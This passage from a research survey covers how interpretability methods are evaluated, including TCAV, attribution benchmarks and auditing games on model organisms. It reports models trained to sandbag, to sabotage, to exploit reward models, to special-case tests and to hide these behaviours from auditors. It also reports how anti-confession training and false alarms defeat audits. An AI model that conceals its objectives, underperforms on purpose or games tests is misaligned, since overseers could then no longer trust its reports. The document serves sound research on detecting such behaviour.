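Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested one method on both easy concepts and a medical problem. The method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), measures how much a concept matters to an image classifier. To find out how much stripes matter to the class "zebra", a researcher does the following:

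1. Collect pictures of striped things and some random pictures, run them all through the network, and save the activations at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept vector v.
3. For each zebra picture x, with activations f(x), calculate how quickly the network's zebra score h rises as the activations move along v. This is S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
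4. Work out the share of zebra pictures for which the zebra score rises:

TCAV score = number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0 / number of zebra pictures

If stripes push the zebra score up in 90 pictures out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9 however weak the push is, because TCAV counts only its direction. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that instead averages S(x), which measures both the direction and strength of the push, and compares the result with the average for random images.

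Any set of pictures will produce a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Because zebra pictures resemble each other, a meaningless vector may by chance raise the zebra score in nearly all of them. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures. They keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5, their null hypothesis. In one layer of a well-known classifier, dots scored high for zebras but failed this test. Among the vectors that passed, stripes always ranked as the most important.

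The test protects against chance results but gives little information about the size of an effect. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs is more than three standard errors from 0.5 and passes easily.

The zebra result agrees with common sense, but this shows only that it is plausible. People know that zebras have stripes, but not whether this network uses them to recognize zebras, since it could have used the grassland instead. To address this, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. The captions were always right for one network and increasingly unreliable for the others. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether each one relied on the picture or the caption. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers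 this varied between networks, and the TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. This is much better evidence than the zebra result, although it provides only an approximate ground truth for a few classes.

The medical problem was diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A model graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe), and the concepts were signs that doctors look for, such as laser scars and tiny bulges in blood vessels. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that points to a more severe grade, which is consistent with the model often grading mild cases as moderate. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight in mild cases.

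If TCAV had rated dots above stripes for zebras, most people would have blamed TCAV. When it disagreed with medical practice on retinal images, the researchers suspected the model. They had a reason, since the model's known errors were consistent with TCAV's result. But if agreement looks like success and disagreement looks like a discovery about the model, it is hard to say what result would have counted as failure. A stronger test, which Kim and colleagues did not run, would have been to retrain the model to rely less on the suspect sign and see whether it over-graded fewer mild cases.

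### Nine explanation methods in 2026

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on three kinds of data. They started from FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds whose class depends on their combination of parts, such as beak, wings and tail. The importance of a part is the change in the model's output when the researchers remove it:

importance of a part = output for the whole bird − output without that part

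Removing part of an ordinary photograph leaves a hole unlike anything in the network's training data, and the hole itself may change the output. FunnyBirds largely avoids this problem because its training data includes birds with missing parts.

The researchers reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, then turned each silhouette into a time series by tracing its outline and recording each point's distance from the centre. For tabular data, they trained a network on three numbers between 0 and 1, and defined a number's importance as the effect of lowering it by 1/100. The table gives each method's average similarity to the ground truth, where 1 is a perfect match and a dash means they did not run the method on that kind of data.

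| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

No method did well on everything. On silhouettes, the best average was 0.380 with a standard deviation of about 0.43, so results varied widely from picture to picture and the small gaps between methods mean little. The ranking also depended on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity on silhouettes but was the best at separating relevant pixels from irrelevant ones, scoring 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. It first divides the picture into segments, which kept it from highlighting the background but didn't help it pick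 out the right part of the bird.

The gradient's near-perfect score on tabular data is largely a result of how the researchers defined the ground truth. They defined it as the effect of a very small change in an input, which is also what a gradient measures. Integrated gradients, as they set it up, instead measures the effect of changing the input from zero to its actual value.

The formula behind the labels shows how different the answers can be. A case is positive if 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) is more than 0.6. When x₁ is 1 and the other two are 0.5, the total is about 0.77. The sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₁ by 1/100 reduces the total by only 0.00006, while lowering x₂ by the same amount reduces it by 0.0028. If importance is defined by the effect of a small change, x₂ is about 45 times as important as x₁. But setting x₁ to zero would cut the total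 by 0.5, while setting x₂ to zero would cut it by only about 0.18, which makes x₁ nearly three times as important as x₂. A user who asked which number contributed most to the total would want the second measure.

Removing one part at a time also misses parts that can substitute for each other, as it does inside a network. If a model can recognise a bird from either its beak or its tail, it still recognises the bird when only one is removed, so both get an importance of zero.

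### From the benchmark to a real model

Several things can stop a good score on these benchmarks from carrying over to a large model and a concept such as deception.

Benchmark networks may lack what makes real networks hard to interpret. Each InterpBench network does one small task, which requires little superposition. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on their benchmark because its networks have few features. Lindner and colleagues warn that a method might exploit the tidiness of a compiled network.

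Easy concepts may also be represented in different layers from harder ones. Kim and colleagues trained classifiers to detect concepts at each layer of a network. The classifiers detected colours accurately throughout, but objects and people became easier to detect in later layers. Benchmark designers need concepts that people can label quickly and agree on, so they choose things like stripes and countries. People disagree about what counts as deception, and a model may represent it differently when flattering a user than when hiding a mistake. Common concepts also have an advantage with SAEs. Song and colleagues found that the most common features reappeared across seeds far more reliably than the rarest. It seems reasonable to treat a method's score on countries as an optimistic estimate of its performance on deception.

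Errors in the labels put a ceiling on scores. If a concept is either present or absent and a share e of the labels are wrong at random, a method that is right a share a of the time will score

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect method scores 95% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to nine. These errors matter little when the methods differ widely in accuracy, but they matter more at high scores, because a method can score 98% only by reproducing many of the labellers' mistakes. Systematic errors are worse, since a method that makes the same mistakes as the labellers can outscore a more accurate one.

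### What failure on an easy test shows

The usual defence of artificial benchmarks is that failing one is informative even if passing is not. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, while passing doesn't guarantee that it will work on real images. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta and colleagues go further, saying that methods that can't find accurate circuits in their small networks will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models.

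Failing an easy test can be stronger evidence about a method than passing it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all new methods work on real models, and that 95% of the methods that work pass the test, along with 60% of those that don't. A pass then raises the chance that a method works from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%.

This depends on working methods almost never failing. If some quirk of the test makes 30% of them fail, a failure lowers the chance that a method works only to 43%, so the evaluator learns very little. The defence therefore holds when the easy case is easier in every respect that matters to the method, and the benchmarks include cases where this may not be true.

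In InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. They suggest this could explain why two of the gradient-based methods did badly. If so, those methods might do better on an ordinary network, contrary to the claim about advanced language models. Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, since the version that averages several gradients did well on the same networks. An SAE could be at a similar disadvantage on a compiled network, because SAEs are meant to separate features that share dimensions, and a compiled network has no such features.

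A method can also fail because of how the researchers ran it. KernelSHAP scored only 0.007 on time series, where it treated every point on an outline of up to 1,251 points as an independent feature. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also gave it a small set of reference examples to keep the computation feasible, which they say may have hurt its performance. The result is a good reason not to use KernelSHAP that way on time series, but it is only weak evidence against using it on a table with three columns.

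And sometimes the answer key is for a different question, as with integrated gradients on the tabular data.

An evaluator can check for such problems by also testing a method that should succeed. In a network as small as InterpBench's, she can swap the activations at each connection, one at a time, without using gradients. If this recovers the known circuit but her gradient-based method doesn't, she can compare the two methods on a network of the same size that learned the task in the ordinary way. If they agree there, the benchmark's unusual gradients probably caused the failure. If they still disagree, she has good reason to distrust her method before trying it on a larger network.

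## Testing on models with deliberately planted behaviours

Tests on benchmark concepts such as cities and stripes have reliable answers, but no auditor needs those answers. Model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted behaviour, are a compromise. Looking for the planted behaviour is close to what a real auditor does, and the researchers who planted it know the answer. However, a method may find the behaviour only because of the artificial way they planted it.

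### How researchers make a model organism

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a typical method in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version praises everything Anthropic's researchers show it but treats other people normally. Another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

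1. They planted the behaviour in one of two ways. For transcript training, they told another model to act as PRISM-4, recorded 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and fine-tuned Llama on these together with 3,000 ordinary conversations. For synthetic-document training, they fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.
2. They trained the model not to confess. An automated attacker tried to extract admissions with direct questions, role play and tricks, and a language model rewrote the confessions to remove anything revealing. The milder version of this training uses only the rewritten replies. The stricter version, called KTO, also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.
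3. They checked that the model still showed the behaviour and rarely admitted to it.

The second step, training the models not to confess, matters because anyone can catch a model that confesses when asked. Before this step, models trained on transcripts confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents on about 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stricter of two ways of discouraging confession cut these rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively. They planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways and combined each with both ways of discouraging confession, which produced 56 models.

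The third step makes the answer key trustworthy. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to sandbag, or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test of it. Such a model is hard to distinguish from one that lost the ability during training. The researchers therefore gave each sandbagger a password that restored its normal performance, and accepted the model only if the password raised its score on at least one test by ten percentage points or more.

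Researchers also need to check that the behaviour stays away when it should. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, measure its rate twice:

r = share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the behaviour

r_c = the same share on matching prompts without the trigger

The researchers meant one of their models to be biased towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. If r and r_c are both high, the model diagnoses arthritis in everyone, and an auditor who reports a gender bias would be wrong.

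### Scoring a blind audit

In an auditing game, a red team prepares the models and a blue team investigates them without knowing how they were trained. Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, gave their blue team five models and asked for the probability that each was sandbagging. To win, the blue team had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every other model. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. The blue team had 160 person-hours, then another 80 in a second phase in which it could also train the models.

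Without innocent models, an auditor who flagged every model as a sandbagger would get a perfect score. The red team could also give models harmless oddities, such as too many double negatives, to provoke false alarms, and this worked. In the first phase the blue team flagged all three innocent models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so it classified only one of the five models correctly. In the second phase it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time, so the first result doesn't show that the blue team's methods were worse than guessing, but it gives no evidence that they were better.

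*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game at Anthropic with five models, three of them trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to read its reports and the most suspicious transcripts. He classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one. The automated auditor on its own flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over all the transcripts hid the incriminating ones.

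The main difference is that these saboteur models were not trained to hide, whereas Taylor's red team was trying to beat the auditors. An audit's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the models concealed their behaviour.

Scoring is harder when the auditor doesn't know what kind of fault to look for. In AuditBench, the investigator submits ten guesses, and a language model decides whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. This is lenient, since the investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In a real audit, a developer would soon start ignoring reports if nine out of ten were wrong.

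### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Reward models make mistakes, and Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores even when they resulted from those mistakes, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three discovered it.

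*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the planted objective by inspecting which SAE features were active. This is good evidence that skilled people can sometimes uncover a concealed objective, but weaker evidence for SAEs, because the teams had several techniques available and there was only one objective to find. Taylor and colleagues add that the earlier game did not let the red team build innocent models to test for false alarms.

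Researchers can't easily repeat such a game to find out which tool made the difference, because the players now know the answer and other expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, replaced the people with agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task on their own. Because an agent can start afresh each time, researchers can run it many times with and without a tool and measure the tool's value by the difference in success rates.

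A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to finding the objective. However, the researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on other models. The agents also had trouble keeping track of long investigations in ways a person would not, so they are an imperfect guide to what would help human auditors.

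### AuditBench and the tool-to-agent gap

AuditBench applies the same idea to its 56 models. The investigator, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one additional tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each model, so every success rate in the table comes from 896 audits. "Scaffolded" means that a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for the tool, runs them all and returns the answers together.

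| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5 |
| Scaffolded text completion | The model continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The model writes the user's message instead of its own reply | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The helper writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | The agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0 |
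| Petri | The agent reads summaries of 50 conversations held by another automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | The agent compares normal replies with replies steered towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools are all black-box. White-box tools helped most on models that had learned their planted behaviours from documents and had the milder training against confession. On those models, five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on models that had the same milder training but had learned from transcripts. On models with the stricter training, they lowered success by an average of three to four percentage points.

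The black-box tools' lead also depends on how the researchers trained the models. It comes mostly from models trained on documents, where scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time after the milder training against confession. Asking a model to continue raw text is a natural way to make it reproduce documents from its training, but a model that developed a fault on its own might not have been trained on such documents. On models trained on transcripts and given the stricter training against confession, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

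In some cases a tool was decisive, though the averages don't show it. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In the version trained on documents and given milder training against confession, the agent exposed this in 1 run out of 16 using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with SAE features about AI governance, 14 with an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations in plain English, and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. Scaffolded user sampling exposed that behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, depending on how it had been planted, because the model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic.

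Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an agent. They ran each one on fixed prompts and asked a judge who knew the planted behaviour whether the output pointed towards it. Some tools that did well on this test gave the agent little or no help. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arises because the agent doesn't always use the tools it has. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. Tools can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The hardest problem is getting from a clue to a hypothesis. When one model couldn't solve a programming problem, it wrote code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems,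 but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never gave the model an impossible problem. Anyone who already knows the answer can see that those features were relevant, so a judge with the answer key is likely to overrate a tool.

The gap depends partly on the agent, Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect it may narrow as agents become more capable. A low score here could therefore mean either that a tool produces poor evidence or that the agent made poor use of good evidence. An evaluator needs both kinds of score to tell which.

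### What training leaves behind

Some methods find planted behaviours with surprising ease. Model diffing compares a model with a reference model, usually the version from before the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, computed

δ = average over many texts of (activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the reference model)

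They used the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the planted behaviour. They translated δ into words and also added it to the model's activations as a steering vector. Training on lists of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. Its δ translated into words like "cat" and "kitty", and when they added δ, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something about cat coffee.

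The researchers gave these results to an agent and tested it on 33 model organisms. The agent identified the general subject of the training for 82% of them without asking the model any questions, and for 91% with five questions. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to identify. The agent with the results earned one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without the results.

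Minder and colleagues interpret diffing's strong results cautiously. If every training example is about cake, a model can fit the examples better by representing cake whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the reference model's values. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training documents less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better. They found little or no such trace after broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. A method that detects δ may therefore miss a fault that arose during ordinary training.

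Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace. One part ordinary text to ten parts planted material greatly reduced it, and with equal parts the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. But one of the models then also learned the planted facts less well, so the result is ambiguous. A behaviour may be hard to find because training left no obvious trace or because the model learned the behaviour less well.

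### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski and colleagues designed their study to separate these explanations. They built 61 model organisms from two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and planted one of three harmless behaviours in each:

- false beliefs about baking cakes
- a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up
- a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military

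They used seven training methods. Six came from running three techniques, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The techniques were transcript training, synthetic-document training and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The seventh method, meant to be more realistic, repeated OLMo's original DPO stage with the planted behaviour worked into part of the data. This was possible because OLMo's developers have published all its training data.

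They adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, as measured by

expression rate = responses that show the behaviour / all responses to relevant prompts

Suppose one model shows a planted behaviour in 80% of relevant conversations and another in 10%. An investigator who reads five such conversations from each model will almost certainly see the behaviour at least once in the first, but has only a 41% chance of seeing it in the second. If she identifies the first model's behaviour more often, she can't attribute that to the training method or the tool, because the difference in rates could explain it. With few exceptions, Szablewski and colleagues kept the rates for each behaviour within six percentage points of the realistic version. They also checked that the models rarely showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts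 (0.14% of the time on average), and excluded some submarine models whose ordinary replies revealed it.

They also made 96 models by distillation, training clean Gemma models only on the text of OLMo model organisms' answers to prompts, or the reverse. The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the behaviour from activations on unrelated prompts.

| How the researchers made the model | Activation-oracle accuracy (%) |
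|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1 |
| Direct training, realistic DPO only | 10.8 |
| Distillation from trained teachers, average | 16.3 |
| Distillation from transcript-trained teachers | 28.9 |
| Distillation from document-trained teachers | 21.7 |
| Distillation from DPO-trained teachers | 5.6 |

The tool did two and a half times as well on directly trained models as on distilled ones, although the behaviours were the same and about equally strong. Accuracy was lower after distillation for every behaviour and both base models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the original training data makes the behaviour easy to detect, and that distilled models don't pick up this style because they learn from the ordinary-sounding answers of the directly trained models.

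Few patterns held up apart from the low scores for distilled models and, usually, for the realistic method. A training method that made the submarine habit easy to find could make the cake beliefs hard to find, and the ranking of methods sometimes differed between OLMo and Gemma. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the oracle's accuracy substantially in two of eight comparisons, raised it substantially in two and left it about the same in four. When the researchers generated new training data for the submarine habit and matched the expression rate again, the resulting models were harder to interpret.

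Repeating the cake experiment with the data in two other orders barely changed the scores, so chance in training is an unlikely explanation. But this check covered only the cake beliefs, which were already hard to find.

Using a reference model also strongly affected the results. The oracle results in the table come from activation differences between a model organism and the model it was trained from. For the Italian-food models, the oracle's scores varied widely between training methods when it was given these differences, but were about the same when it was given only the organism's own activations. This fits Minder and colleagues' account, in which diffing detects traces of the training as well as the planted behaviour.

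Both base models have only about a billion parameters, probably too few for sophisticated deception. The harmless behaviours may also be easier to spot from a few words. "Pasta" in an oracle's answer strongly hints at a preference for Italian food, but no single word reveals that a model understates its abilities. Expression rates also matched only within each behaviour. The submarine models showed their habit in roughly three quarters of relevant replies and the Italian-food models in about an eighth, so comparisons between behaviours can't separate the effect of the kind of behaviour from the effect of its strength.

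The lowest accuracy may not be the most realistic either. A distilled model is still a small model fine-tuned on a narrow subject, and nobody has shown that natural faults are as well hidden as its planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would also help with natural ones.

### When training damages the model

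Planting a behaviour can also damage the model in other ways, and measuring how often the behaviour appears does not detect this damage. Wang and colleagues describe two models that expressed the cake beliefs about equally often. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself.

General damage to a model's abilities seems to affect interpretability results. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the models from the Lottery study and found that the logit lens revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their original abilities. The correlation was 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with the quality of ordinary chat. Because only a handful of methods produced the 19 models, these correlations could reflect some other effect of the methods. Still, they suggest that artificial training can bias a test in either direction, since a trace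 like δ makes a behaviour too easy to find and general damage may make it too hard.

They recommend DPO over ordinary fine-tuning on examples, followed by merging the trained model with the original:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

At q = 1 the planted behaviour is at full strength, and at q = 0 it is gone. Researchers look for a value in between that keeps the behaviour and restores most of the lost ability. They then have to remeasure the expression rate, because merging changes it.

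Wang and colleagues advise against routinely adding chat data, since some transcript-trained models with added chat data were worse at chat and reasoned in a noticeably different style from the original model. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without removing the planted behaviour. The Lottery results don't support a general rule either way, so it is safer to measure the effect of mixing on each new set of models.

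### Building a fairer test

To test whether a tool finds hidden behaviours, an evaluator should plant each one in several ways. A reasonable minimum would be training on transcripts, training on documents, DPO, and distillation from a DPO-trained teacher, each on at least two base models. She should report each result separately, because an average over easy and hard models depends mostly on how many of each she made.

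Before anyone runs the tool, the benchmark's designer should make sure that the models show the planted behaviour at similar rates on prompts not used in training, rarely show it elsewhere, and can still hold a normal conversation. The benchmark also needs control models that went through similar training on harmless material, and a scoring rule that penalises false positives. Tool developers need separate models to practise on. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for this, although they still included them in the benchmark.

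 Keeping the practice models out of the final score would be cleaner.

The number of models matters more than the number of runs on each. Sixteen audits of one model give a precise success rate for that model but little evidence about how the tool would do on another. If ties were impossible, a tool that made no difference would still beat chat alone on all of five independently made models about 3% of the time. Winning on all of three or four models is even more likely to happen by chance, so it is weak evidence that the tool helps.

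Finally, investigators should get a reference model only if real auditors would have one. A developer who wants to know what fine-tuning changed has the earlier version, so diffing the two models is a fair method. An outside auditor may receive only the finished model. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many of the most advanced models have no natural reference, because the behaviour of interest could have entered at any stage of training. When it isn't clear what access auditors will have, the evaluator can run the test with and without the reference model and publish both scores. A tool that succeeds only with the reference model can be used to check changes to a model, but its users should know about this limit before they try it on an unfamiliar one.

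## Comparing with simpler methods

An interpretability method can be correct and stable, and can even find planted behaviours, without being worth using. Suppose a company trains a probe on a chatbot's activations to flag conversations about prescription drugs, and the probe catches 95% of them. If searching for forty drug names catches 96% with no more false alarms, the company has no reason to run the probe, even though it works. The company would have to test the keyword search to find this out.

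An interpretability method should be judged by how far it beats the best simpler alternative. Researchers usually choose the alternative themselves and hope it will lose, so most problems with these comparisons come from that choice.

### What makes a comparison fair

An interpretability method and its baseline should have the same data. If the method learns from 144 labelled examples, the baseline should get the same 144. The baseline also shouldn't get labels that the interpretability method lacks, because comparing a probe trained on labelled examples with an SAE feature that someone picked by reading its description mostly measures the value of the labels.

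The interpretability method and the simpler baseline should have the same access to the model. An auditor who can read a model's activations can usually also fine-tune it or write the first words of its answers, so a baseline limited to chatting with the model is too weak. Both methods should also be allowed the same number of questions, since an auditor learns more from 50 answers than from five, whichever method they use.

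Researchers should put as much effort into tuning the baseline as into tuning their own method. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of her method on the test data. All 20 are equally good, but the measured scores have random noise with a standard deviation of two points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. If she ran an equally good baseline once, her method will appear better by about that much. Choosing the setting on separate data removes this bias. If some settings really are better than others, she should also try 20 settings of the baseline.

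Finally, researchers should compare a method with the best baseline that exists, which may be one they haven't heard of. They can't prove that no better baseline exists, but they can search hard for one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) searched for tasks on which SAEs help, hoping that SAEs would outperform the baselines. They admit in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results misled them several times, and that the improvements disappeared whenever they worked hard enough on a baseline.

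| What the method is for | Simpler methods to try first |
|---|---|
| Detecting a concept | Count words; ask a language model whether the concept is present; train a linear probe |
| Changing a model's behaviour | Write a better prompt; fine-tune on the same examples; steer with the difference between two average activations |
| Removing an unwanted clue | Delete the words that carry it; write new examples that lack it |
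| Finding an unknown behaviour or its cause | Ask the model; start its answer for it; read its written reasoning; search its training data |

### SHIFT and the deleted pronouns

SHIFT, which Marks helped develop, shows how a baseline added later can change what a result means. The task is to predict people's professions from short biographies when profession and gender are perfectly correlated in the training data. If every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor is a man, a classifier can succeed by using gender alone, and will then get male nurses wrong. The usual remedies need some biographies that break the pattern, but the task's rules allow none.

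SHIFT replaces the missing data with human judgement:

1. The researchers build a profession classifier on top of a language model's activations.
2. They break the activations into SAE features and look for those that seem to concern gender.
3. They disable these features and train the classifier's last layer again on the same biased biographies.

The researchers compared SHIFT with a concept bottleneck, a network that makes its decisions using only a list of human-named concepts. They thought this was the only reasonable competitor, and SHIFT looked impressive. Deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier on the remaining text later turned out to work about as well.

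SHIFT still removed a clue without any data that isolated it, as its developers said. But the experiment is now much weaker evidence that doing this requires SAE features, because the result is consistent with SHIFT being a complicated way to delete pronouns. To rule that out, researchers would need a task on which SHIFT succeeds and deleting words fails.

The result makes Marks less confident that SHIFT will work on harder tasks, but he does not think it undermines the general argument that some clues are very hard to isolate with data. His example is the difference between a model that tells people what it thinks is correct and one that tells them what they think is correct, which no list of words can separate. A commenter doubted that the problem would come up in practice, because anyone willing to do a lot of interpretability work could put the same effort into making better data. That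 seems right for nurses, since biographies of male nurses are easy to write, but it is less convincing when no human knows the answer to a question and so nobody can label the correct replies.

Marks also considers what to conclude from a strong baseline. The task may have been easier than it looked, which makes success on it weaker evidence for the method, or interpretability may beat simpler methods less often than people hoped. Which conclusion applies depends on the baseline. In the 2025 auditing game, searching the training data by meaning worked well for finding the hidden objective, and Marks takes this mostly as evidence that there is less need for interpretability. If linear probes find misleading patterns in a dataset as well as SAEs do, SAEs deserve less credit, but some of that credit goes to another way of reading activations. However, he does not count a probe as interpretability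 if people use it only as a classifier and never study the direction it found.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on the same 500 concepts, using two layers each of two Gemma 2 chat models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features. Each concept had 144 training examples, some written by a language model to contain the concept and others that lacked it. The test set of about 72 examples also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

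The benchmark has two parts. In the detection part, each method scores passages by how strongly the concept is present, and the result is an AUROC. In the steering part, each method has to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

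score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, while one full of the concept but rated 0 for fluency scores 0. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 settings, chose the best on half the requests and reported the result on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
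| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The two SAE rows show why methods should be compared using the same labelled data. An SAE feature chosen by its description did badly at detection, but the other methods had seen labelled examples. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the feature, most of the gap disappeared. Even then, the SAE only matched a program that counts words. That program probably benefited from quirks in machine-written text and might do worse on text written by people.

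Directions that detect a concept well often work poorly for steering. Choosing features with labels did not improve steering, and the linear probe had one of the best detection scores but one of the worst steering scores.

AxBench may somewhat understate how well SAEs work. Wu and colleagues say that the automatic descriptions often pick out single words and miss broader ideas, so poor descriptions may explain part of the SAEs' failure. For the smaller model, they also used SAEs trained on the version without chat training, because no others were available.

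In a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) found better descriptions of SAE features using posts that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had labeled with tags such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest, and dropped those that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output. They then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs and tuned the steering strength separately for each. With these changes, SAEs came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but remained behind prompting.

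Prompting and SAE steering were tested on the same tags and requests, so their scores can be compared directly. LoRA's score isn't directly comparable, because it is an average over concepts that Wu and colleagues assigned, while the SAE score covers only tags for which a search had already found a good feature. The rebuttal is good evidence that some SAE features steer well and that their original descriptions made this hard to see. But a developer who needs to steer towards a particular concept still can't rely on finding a feature for it.

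Jørgensen and Hansen also remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That matters for judging how much of a concept a direction captures, but not for someone who just wants the model to talk about baseball. Prompting's score also rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE score hardly changed.

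### Probing for harmful requests

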